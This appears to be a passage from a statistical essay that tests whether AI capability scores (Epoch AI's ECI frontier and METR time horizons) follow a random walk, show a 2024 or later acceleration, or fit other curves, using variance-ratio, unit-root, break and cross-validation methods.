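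The formula assumes that shocks have the same variance throughout. Capability data may not meet this condition. A company might make small updates for a year and then release a much larger model, and on METR's scale, as Fithian argues, jumps between 2 and 30 minutes aren't comparable with jumps elsewhere. A random walk with unequal shocks still has a true ratio of 1, but the estimate is more or less precise depending on how the large shocks are arranged. Lo and MacKinlay therefore derived a version that estimates the variance of each ρ(k) from the data instead of assuming 1/T. With x(t) for a change minus the average change, the estimate is

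δ(k) = Σ x(t)² x(t−k)² / (Σ x(t)²)²

and the variance of VR(q) is the sum of 4(1 − k/q)² δ(k). If large shocks come close together, the products in the numerator are large and the standard error grows.

Both versions rely on approximations meant for long series. The statistics program EViews also offers a "wild bootstrap", which subtracts the average from each change and multiplies the result by a random number with mean zero and variance one, such as −1 or +1 chosen by coin flip. This removes any correlation between changes but keeps the arrangement of large and small ones. Repeating it thousands of times shows how much the ratio varies by chance.

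When several values of q are tested, one may look significant by luck, as can happen when every new record is checked against a trend line. *Synchronization Reveals Market Structure That Classical Randomness Tests Cannot Detect* (2026) computes ratios for 2, 4, 8 and 16 periods and rejects the random walk only if the smallest p-value is below a quarter of the usual cut-off.

### What score error does to the ratio

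Measurement error pushes the ratio below 1 even if true capability is a perfect random walk. Suppose true capability receives a lasting shock with variance U each period, and each published score adds an independent error with variance E. The difference between two scores contains one error from each. A one-period change then has variance U + 2E, and a q-period change has variance qU + 2E, because the errors in between cancel:

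VR(q) = (qU + 2E) / (q(U + 2E))

If the two variances are equal, VR(2) is 4/6, or 2/3, and VR(4) is 6/12, or 1/2. An unusually high score produces a large gain followed by a small one, and the test can't distinguish this pattern from capability that really returns to a trend line.

With 24 steps, even an error this large would usually go undetected. The estimate of VR(2) would vary around 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. It would be significant only if it fell below 0.60, which would happen about 35% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 64 steps, or more than five years of monthly data.

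### The ECI frontier month by month

Nobody appears to have published a variance-ratio test on AI capability scores. The calculation below illustrates the method using Epoch AI's table of frontier scores.

The test needs equally spaced observations, but the records since September 2024 came between 16 and 104 days apart. A simple solution is to take the highest score so far at the end of each month, so a month without a new record has a gain of zero. Beginning at the end of June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.00, and ending in June 2026 gives 24 steps. A much earlier start would mostly add zeros, because GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023. These are the 13 months with a gain:

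| Month | New record-setter | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 |
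| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The total gain over the 24 months is 32.48 points, so the average is 1.353 points a month. Subtracting this average from each monthly gain, squaring the results and adding them up gives 81.77. Dividing by 23, one less than the number of gains, gives a one-month variance of 3.56.

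There are 23 overlapping two-month changes, starting with June to August 2024 and July to September 2024. Subtracting twice the average monthly change from each, squaring the results and adding them gives 114.23. Lo and MacKinlay's divisor for overlapping changes is q(T−q+1)(1−q/T), which is 42.17 here and already includes the division by q. Dividing 114.23 by 42.17 gives 2.71, and dividing that by 3.56 gives a VR(2) of 0.76. The same steps for four-month changes give 95.33/70, or 1.36, and a VR(4) of 0.38.

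| | VR(2) | VR(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Standard error, constant variance | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Standard error, changing variance | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Distance from 1, in standard errors | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.6 to 1.7 |

Neither ratio differs significantly from 1, so the data are compatible with a random walk. They are also compatible with a fixed trend line with independent scatter, which implies ratios of 0.5 and 0.25. The estimates fall between the values implied by the two models and are too imprecise to distinguish them. The monthly method also lowers the ratios, because irregular releases produce flat months followed by catch-up jumps, which look like reversals.

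Two gains account for most of the short-term reversal. In September and December 2024, o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than 6 points, with months of no gain on either side. Starting the series in December 2024, after both jumps, raises VR(2) from 0.76 to 1.05. Small revisions to the scores can also change the series. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's scores, Fable 5 had 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29, so Fable 5 would not have set a record.

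Another way to deal with irregular dates is to keep the actual gaps and compare variances per day. Under a random walk, a gain's squared deviation from the drift, divided by the days it covers, has the same expected value whether the gain spans one gap or two. The 12 gaps between the 13 models in the table give 0.058 for single gaps and 0.024 for pairs, after a correction for estimating the drift from the same data. The ratio is 0.41, just below the lower limit of 0.43 for 12 steps. This is weak evidence against a random walk, because the limit assumes equal gaps and a long series, and 0.41 is the lowest VR(2) value from several versions of the same calculation. Almost a third of the single-gap variance also comes from one gap, in which o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.43 points after only 16 days. An error of a point or two would look like very fast change over such a short gap, though it would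 matter little over 100 days.

The data count against strong momentum. If successive monthly gains had a correlation of 0.45, VR(2) would be 1.45 and the estimate would rarely fall as low as 0.76. However, the test has very little power to detect a change in the pace of progress. If the drift had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year halfway through a 24-month series with the same monthly variance, VR(2) would rise only to about 1.09 and VR(4) to about 1.26. Both are well within the ranges expected by chance, so the test could fail to reject a random walk with constant drift despite a real acceleration.

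### Unit-root tests

Economists more often ask whether a series returns to its trend with a unit-root test. The name comes from the equation for a random walk, in which the previous value has a coefficient of exactly one. The Dickey-Fuller test estimates

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + ct + φy(t−1) + u(t)

Under the null hypothesis, φ is zero, so the current level doesn't affect the next change and the series is a random walk. If φ is negative, a high level leads to smaller gains, and the series returns to its trend line. The usual significance tables don't apply, because a random walk tends to produce a negative estimate of φ by chance. With a trend in the equation and about 25 observations, the estimate must be 3.60 standard errors below zero to be significant at the 0.05 level, instead of the usual two or so.

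For the monthly ECI frontier, φ is −0.61, which is 3.07 standard errors below zero. That would be clearly significant by the ordinary standard but isn't by the correct one, so the test fails to reject a random walk. The estimate is still far from a random walk, since taken literally it means that 61% of any gap from the line disappears within a month.

The KPSS test swaps the hypotheses, so the deterministic trend becomes the null. It fits a line, keeps a running total of the deviations from it, and measures how far that total strays from zero. Temporary deviations soon cancel, but lasting shocks keep the series on one side of the line for a long time, so the total grows. The test rejects the deterministic trend at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 0.146. On the ECI data, the statistic is 0.22 assuming the deviations are independent from month to month, which rejects the trend, but 0.14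 after adjusting for correlation over two months, which doesn't. With that adjustment, the two tests reject neither model.

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples*, used simulations to compare the variance ratio test with the Dickey-Fuller test and the Box-Pierce test, which adds up squared correlations between changes. With a suitable sampling interval, the variance ratio test was as powerful as the other two against a series that returns to its mean. It was more powerful against two kinds of series that have lasting shocks but aren't pure random walks. One of these was a random walk with temporary deviations added, which is close to what score error would produce. The variance ratio test was also more reliable when the variance changed over time. These advantages don't make up for the shortage of data in a series of 24 steps.

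### Separating score error from lasting shocks

A state-space model doesn't force a choice between a random walk and a fixed line. It treats true capability s(t) as hidden and uses one equation for its movement and another for the published score:

s(t) = s(t−1) + b + u(t)

y(t) = s(t) + e(t)

The shocks u(t) have lasting effects, while each error e(t) affects only one score. The model is a random walk with drift if there are no score errors, and a deterministic trend with independent deviations if there are no lasting shocks.

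The usual way to estimate s(t) is the Kalman filter. It predicts each new score, then moves its estimate of capability part of the way towards the actual result. The fraction is P/(P + E), where P is the variance of the prediction's error about true capability and E is the variance of the score error, so a noisier score moves the estimate less. If lasting shocks and score errors have the same variance, the fraction settles at 0.62. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's trend line. If the filter had predicted a score on that line, it would treat 3.7 of the six points as capability and the other 2.3 as error.

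The two variances are hard to estimate. The only information scores alone provide about them is how gains correlate over time, which the variance ratio also uses, and 24 steps are too few to estimate that correlation precisely. Published error bars could supply the missing information. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the size of the error in its own capability scores differs greatly between models, so the error bars need to be specific to each model. On the ECI frontier, the published 90% intervals imply standard deviations from about 0.9 points for o1 to 2.0 for Fable 5.

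If these errors were independent, they would contribute about 3.7 to the variance of an average step between records. The total variance of those steps around the drift is only about 2.6, which leaves nothing for lasting shocks. With 12 steps, the shortfall could be due to chance. The errors also probably aren't independent, since successive record-setters are scored on many of the same benchmarks. A good state-space model of the ECI would therefore need both the intervals and the correlations between the errors, but the table doesn't include the correlations.

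Another option is to go back to individual task results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this with a Bayesian model of METR's data, so uncertainty about each AI model's ability carries through to the trend. Straight and curved trends fit about equally well but give forecasts that differ by many months. Modelling the error properly shows this uncertainty but can't make up for the missing observations.

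### Other technologies as random walks

One way to deal with short series is to study many of them together. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 annual values, too few for unit-root tests to be useful. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with its own drift and variance, and tested how well this predicted the size of forecast errors.

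Suppose we estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and forecast τ years ahead. The error has two parts. Shocks in the coming τ years add up to a variance of τσ². The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies it by τ, so its error contributes τ²σ²/m. The total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, the shocks contribute 10σ² to the expected squared error and uncertainty about the drift contributes 20σ², so most of the error comes from not knowing the drift precisely. Because σ² is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 for m = 5, to get the expected squared error in units of the estimated variance.

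They then made forecasts from each possible past year, using the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing successive changes to be positively correlated fixed this. In the modified model, each year's change also contains θ times the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors at almost every forecast distance. This value of θ implies a correlation of 0.45 between successive changes and a VR(2) of 1.45. Estimating θ from the individual series and averaging gave only 0.25, which fitted the forecast errors poorly, so the true size of the correlation is uncertain.

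For the ECI frontier, most ratios are below 1, but this may reflect the measurements more than the technologies. Many of Farmer and Lafond's costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year creates positive correlation between successive changes. ECI scores are single measurements, and their individual errors create negative correlation. Farmer and Lafond's data also have yearly steps, while the ECI series has monthly ones.

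Their results also suggest caution about assuming that a recent rate will last. Forecasts improved as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as expected if the drift is constant. Some technologies had clear breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Over long horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so we might expect an erratic record from a field improving as quickly as AI. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing cumulative production did little to reduce the errors.

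Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough second check on how surprising Fable 5.2's score is. From the June 2026 record of 162.48, five more months at 1.353 points each give a forecast of 169.2 for the end of November. With 24 monthly steps and a variance of 3.56, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about one standard deviation above the forecast, which is unremarkable for a random walk, although the score comes from a later version of the index. But the one-month variance probably includes score error and the effects of release dates, neither of which accumulates. Using the four-month changes instead, which imply a variance of 1.36 a month, reduces the standard deviation to 2.9 points and puts Fable 5.2 about 1.7 standard deviations above the forecast. That is close to the result from Epoch AI's trend line, where the score was at the top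 edge of the 90% band. How surprising the score is depends on how much of the earlier scatter was lasting, and two years of records aren't enough to tell.

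## Testing for a change in the rate of progress

The variance ratio can miss even a doubling of the pace, because it measures how gains vary rather than how large they are before and after some date. A break test compares the two periods. It fits a single line to the whole series, then a line that may change at some date, and checks whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain.

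### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. Let R₁ be the sum of squared deviations from a single line, and R₂ the sum when each side of the date has its own line. R₂ can never be larger than R₁, because two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test statistic is

F = ((R₁ − R₂)/k) / (R₂/(n − m))

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number of parameters in the model with a break, and k is the number of those parameters that the single line lacks. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the remaining scatter. If nothing changed and the deviations are independent, F is usually close to 1.

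OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, which gives us a date that doesn't come from the scores themselves. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, 18 models set a record on the ECI when they came out: five from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 13 from o1-mini onwards. A single line leaves a sum of squares of 166.7, and two lines leave 19.3. With k = 2 and m = 4,

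F = (147.4/2) / (19.3/14) = 53.5

The 5% critical value is 3.74. The slope rises from 2.3 points a year to 14.2.

The F of 53.5 makes the break look more certain than it is, for three reasons. People had seen the scores before they chose reasoning models as the dividing line, so the date wasn't truly fixed in advance. The test also assumes that the deviations are independent, and the earlier slope depends heavily on one model.

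### Searching for the date

If only one parameter can change and the series is long, the 5% critical value of F for a date fixed in advance is 3.84, the square of 1.96. An analyst who tries every date and reports the largest F will pass 3.84 roughly 40% of the time when nothing has changed, because each date is another chance to pass it. In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated critical values for this largest F, known as sup-F. If the search skips the first and last 15% of the series, where one side would have too few observations, the 5% value is 8.85 (later corrected to 8.68). To be significant at the 5% level, the change at the best date must therefore be about three standard errors instead of two.

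Andrews's table applies to a series without a trend, such as one whose average may shift. An analyst has less freedom to fit noise with a bend in a trend line, where the two parts must meet, because moving the bend by a month hardly changes the fit. With the same trimming, the critical value for a bend is about 6.4, based on a geometric formula by Harold Hotelling.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best single date, then tests whether another break improves the fit by more than the best of many useless breaks would. The threshold rises with each break, from about 8.6 for the first to 10.1 for the second. Capability series rarely have enough models for a second break, since each segment needs at least three or four.

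Most work on AI uses segmented regression with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead of a significance test:

BIC = n ln(R/n) + p ln(n)

R is the sum of squared deviations and p is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred, so an extra parameter must improve the fit enough to offset its penalty. With 17 observations, the penalty is 2.8 per parameter, or 5.7 for a bend, which needs a new slope and a date. That is fairly small. If the data came from a straight line with independent scatter, the model with a bend would still have the lower BIC about one time in six, according to Hotelling's formula. With the Akaike criterion (AIC), where the penalty is 2 per parameter, the bend would be preferred about a third of the time.

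Epoch AI applied both criteria to ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, including 17 record-setters. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024. Adding it lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 and AIC from 48.8 to 43.6. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, the number by which a reader should multiply their prior odds of a bend. Someone who initially thought a straight line four times as likely as a bend would then favour the bend only slightly.

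We can also work back from the AIC values to an F statistic of about 10. If the break date had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be 0.007. Allowing for Epoch AI's search across the middle 80% of the dates raises it to about 0.04. The evidence is much weaker than in the Chow test above, mainly because this series starts 15 months before GPT-4. Scores rose quickly in those months, so progress before the break looks faster overall.

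### Lasting shocks and false breaks

All of these p-values rest on the assumption that successive deviations from the line are independent. A random walk with drift violates this assumption, because it can stay above the fitted line for a year and below it for the next. A line with a bend fits such a pattern well, even though the drift never changed.

If we fit a straight line to a random walk and then allow a bend at the midpoint, the bend accounts on average for about three-eighths of the squared scatter around the line. With 17 observations, that gives an F statistic of 8.4, above the 5% critical value of 4.6. F also grows with the number of observations, so daily or weekly data would make the false break look more certain. In Epoch AI's series, even at the best-fitting date, the bend accounts for 42% of the squared scatter, which a random walk could easily have produced.

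The remedy is to test the gains instead of the levels. In a random walk, a change in slope is a change in the average gain, so the usual tests for averages apply. From June 2024 to June 2026, the ECI frontier rose by 16.2 points a year. The table compares this with the pace before June 2024, measured from three possible starting points. The last column gives a range because the one-month and four-month changes in the ECI imply different variances, as the variance-ratio calculation showed.

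| Start of the earlier period | Points a year until June 2024 | Later pace minus earlier | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 1.8 to 2.9 |

Andrews's table does apply here, and it sets the threshold at about 3.0 standard errors when the date is chosen from the data. None of the three comparisons reaches that. The estimated speed-up also ranges from 1.6 times to more than 5 times, depending on the starting model. Gopher's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 82 to 110, so the first row is the least reliable. GPT-4 is also an awkward starting point, because it was itself a large jump that no other model beat for almost a year, and a series that starts at the top of a jump will usually look slow at first.

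The ECI is probably not a pure random walk, since some of its monthly variation is temporary score error. The strength of the evidence therefore lies between these results and the Chow test. The frontier very likely moved faster after mid-2024 than in the year before, but this doesn't show that progress changed from one steady rate to a faster steady rate.

### Jumps that look like faster growth

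A one-time jump can also look like a change in slope. If a series grows steadily but jumps by J points halfway through a period of T years, a straight line fitted to it will be too steep by 1.5J/T. A six-point jump in a three-year series therefore adds 3 points a year to the estimated slope. Similarly, a model that allows the slope to change but doesn't allow a jump can only represent the jump as a period of faster growth.

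The 2024 data contain a jump as well as a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. In the September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, and the line for other models is at about 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals almost nine months of progress at the older models' pace of 6.4 points a year.

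Much of the slope change depends on GPT-4. Without it, the scores of the other four record-setters before o1-mini rise at 11.5 points a year instead of 2.3, which is not far below the later 14.2. F falls from 53.5 to 7.2. That is still above the fixed-date critical value, but most of the remaining break is the 4.7-point jump. Dropping GPT-4 goes too far, because the long spell without a new record really happened. But how slow progress looks before o1-mini depends on GPT-4's exact score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of that interval, the earlier slope would be 6.9 points a year.

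If reasoning models caused the faster progress, the bend should be in September 2024, but most estimates put it in the spring or earlier. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI bend runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out. The jump also helps explain these early dates, because a connected line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level after it. Epoch AI's two lines meet in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a bend that spring is about what we would expect if a jump and a steeper slope both arrived in September. An early bend therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, and it is poor evidence for some other change in the spring.

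### The published estimates for 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and also tested for a change in the rate of progress. They estimated capability scores for 179 models from results on 38 benchmarks, then searched for the point where a change in slope best fit the frontier scores. They counted a change as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, and the change in 2024 fell just short. They call the method ad hoc, partly because it often detected accelerations in simulated data that had none.

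| Estimate | Models | Date of break | Rate before and after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, capability score | 179 | April 2024 | 0.352 and 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 149, with 17 records | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 and 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Kwa and colleagues, time horizon | about 6 since 2024 | early 2024 | doubling every 7 and 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, time horizon | 33, with 15 records | October 2024 | | 1.4 |

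The top two rows are almost the same estimate, because the ECI uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so their slopes convert to roughly 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are wide: 6 to 11 points a year before the break, 13 to 18 after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. Epoch AI calculated them by resampling the models with replacement and refitting the bend each time. The intervals reflect the effect of having these particular models in the data, but they don't allow for lasting shocks, because resampling treats the models as independent draws.

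The time-horizon estimates are even less certain. In the METR data that Epoch AI lists, only four record-setting models came before June 2024, and two of those date from 2019 and 2020. The last model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a very wide interval, as METR (2026) stresses. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months on average. That doubling time would be 6.7 months, almost the old pace, if Opus 4.5 were at the bottom of its interval, and 2.8 months if it were at the top. A regression is less sensitive to the Opus 4.5 estimate because it also uses the models in between.

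A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong tested whether the bend in METR's series depends on a few models. It fitted a straight line and a bent one to the logarithm of the record horizons, and the bent line had the better BIC. It then repeated the comparison several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. The bent line still had the better BIC in most cases. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May of that year. The earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023.

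This is good evidence that no single model creates the bend, but much weaker evidence that the pace changed. Any two of the reduced data sets share about 80% of their points, so their results are bound to be similar. We would have to double the spread between those results to get an ordinary standard error, at least for a statistic that changes smoothly with the data. Removing models also wouldn't reveal a lasting shock. If a run of good luck had lifted every model after mid-2024, the remaining models would still be just as high after one was removed. A change in the tests would likewise affect the remaining models as well as the removed ones.

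Korenblit reached a more cautious result with a model that carries measurement error through to the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had left out a bent line because fitting it would take too long, so Korenblit added one. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14, a ratio of almost 8. But the bent line received 64% of the weight when the analysis combined it with a straight line, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The ratio can be large even when the evidence is weak if the slope before the bend is close to zero and estimated from only a few models.

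### What the two series share

The ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence for the 2024 break, though its supporters often point out that both show it. The two measures cover many of the same models, both depend heavily on coding and reasoning, and both use S-shaped curves to convert test results into a scale. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score with an R² of 0.85. When two measures are that closely related, a bend in one will usually appear in the other, whether the models or the tests caused it.

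The tests could have caused the apparent speed-up if newer ones separate strong models more finely. One critical analysis of the ECI's fitted parameters found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. In METR's suite, the apparent speed-up would appear where the suite moves from very short software tasks, which make up about a quarter of the total, to longer ones.

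This explanation doesn't fit the timing in METR's series well. GPT-4 already had an average score of 0.36 on the suite in March 2023, well past the first quarter of the tasks. Any bend caused by the join should have appeared by then, at least nine months before most estimates of the break. Models start passing longer tasks before they finish all the short ones, so the timing doesn't rule the explanation out, but it makes a bend in the middle of 2024 hard to attribute to the join.

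Other measures provide more useful evidence. Epoch AI built a separate index from answers to individual mathematics questions, and it also began rising faster. The result held when Epoch AI used the main numbered releases of three companies instead of record-setting models, so it doesn't come from picking lucky high scores. But a single straight line best fitted an index based on WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools. Methods of this kind therefore don't produce a bend in every data set.

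WeirdML supports both sides to some extent. No bend was detected in its scores, which is what a critic would expect from one fixed test whose sharpness never changed. But Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, and notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real bend could have gone undetected. The best reading is that something changed in coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon adds little support for this reading and is almost no evidence about work that is hard to check.

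### The frontier in autumn 2026

By June 2026, there was no good evidence of a second break. Among the 13 record-setters since o1-mini, the best-fitting date for a bend is in late October 2025, when the slope rises from 12.6 to 17.3 points a year. The F value for this bend is 4.1, which is below the critical value of 4.96 for a date fixed in advance, and the critical value for a date found by searching is higher.

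Epoch AI's data up to 1 September contain no score above the 162.48 that Claude Fable 5 set in June. The record then rose several times. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

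This would count as a break under an ordinary regression. A line through the 13 earlier record-setters predicts 167.9 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% interval from 165.4 to 170.4. The actual score is 4.3 standard errors above the prediction. Epoch AI's interval is nearly twice as wide and reaches 174. It comes from 500 versions of the index, each with its own trend line, so it includes uncertainty about the scale as well as scatter around the line.

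The wider interval is the right one because the scores of unchanged models rose during the autumn. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison. Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 by late October, and GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Comparing Astra's original score with Fable 5.2's would therefore show a jump of 8 points, of which 3 come from the revision. If Fable 5.2's score is also 3 points higher than the September version of the index would have given it, its lead over the trend line falls to about 3 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is borderline even for a model chosen in advance.

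A jump in the overall index can also reflect which skills the newest benchmarks test. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. If the index had given more weight to software, Fable 5.1 would have kept the highest overall score and the frontier would have risen later.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from different companies and reached the top of the index within weeks of each other, so Fable 5.2's score is less likely to be a fluke. But both models were scored on many of the same tests, so the second score does little to distinguish a faster pace from a stretched scale. The autumn scores are a reason to suspect a further acceleration, but they don't establish one. A fair test would score every record-setting model since September 2024 on one version of the index and include several models from after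 the suspected break. A search that excludes the first and last 15% of the series as possible break dates couldn't consider September 2026 until the series reaches January 2027.

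## Telling exponential growth, faster growth and a plateau apart

Break tests look for a date when the pace changed. Many claims about AI instead concern whether the whole time-horizon curve is exponential, faster than exponential, or an S-curve that will soon level off. These shapes can look almost the same over the years we have data for, yet give forecasts that are years apart.

### Forecasts instead of fits

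A curve with more parameters can usually fit past data more closely, whether or not its extra bends are real. Predicting data that wasn't used to fit the curve is a stricter test.

The first five reasoning models to set an ECI record ran from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025. A quadratic curve fits their scores better than a straight line, with a sum of squared errors of 2.6 instead of 4.8. The table extends both fits and compares them with the next three records in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

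| Model | Released | Score | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.5 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.9 | 147.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.6 | 147.1 |

The line's typical error is 1.8 points, and the quadratic's is 3.9. The quadratic peaks in August 2025, so someone who trusted the better fit would have predicted a plateau just as GPT-5 came out. (Epoch AI has revised the index since then, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time.)

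The result of one such comparison could be luck, so expanding-window cross-validation repeats the comparison many times. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some cutoff date, forecasts the scores of the following months and records the errors. The analyst then moves the cutoff forward by one observation and repeats the process, and finally chooses the curve with the lowest average error.

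A test of forecasting should hide the latest data. Ordinary cross-validation hides a random part instead, so the curve often has points on both sides of the gap, which makes filling it much easier than forecasting. Cross-validation does suit other questions. METR (2026) hid whole families of tasks to compare ways of modelling success against task length, and found that one slope shared by all AI models predicted the hidden results best, because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

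Forecasters can also test methods on past data before choosing one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared several methods on six older benchmarks and then applied the best one to three tests of agents. Its curves are S-shaped, so they can't forecast a score above 100%.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough comparison of this kind is the April 2026 study in which Epoch AI found separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and an index based on WeirdML.

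| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one bend if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct), with c > 0 |
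| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

This table uses a log scale for the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon in hours is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing much faster than that.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used the record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing a line from each record to the next. Drawing lines prevents a period with many releases from looking like one of fast progress.

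The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors for the next data point and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use six months as the main window, which was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on the limited history available.

To check whether a ranking depended on a few models, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. For the daily series, it dropped each continuous stretch covering a tenth of the data. A curve counted among the best if it ranked above the overall top curve in at least 5% of these reruns.

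The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures, and this held for all four ways of preparing the data. But on any one measure, several accelerating curves did about as well, so the study can't establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, which has a short history, a single line did best.

Epoch AI describes the leave-one-out check as an approximation, not a formal statistical test. It also warns that the speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within months of each other, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the study can't show which of them mattered.

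I see two limits in the study. Its forecast windows overlap, so one surprising model affects several of them. For the ECI, only three non-overlapping six-month windows fit between June 2024 and the study's publication. The list of curves also has no S-curve, and its five smooth curves can only bend upwards. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but it hardly tests for a plateau.

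Two records that came out after the study provide a small new test. A line fitted to the 11 reasoning-model records up to March 2026 predicts scores of 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5. They scored 161.7 and 162.5, slightly above the line, so progress had not begun to level off by June.

### Four curves through METR's data

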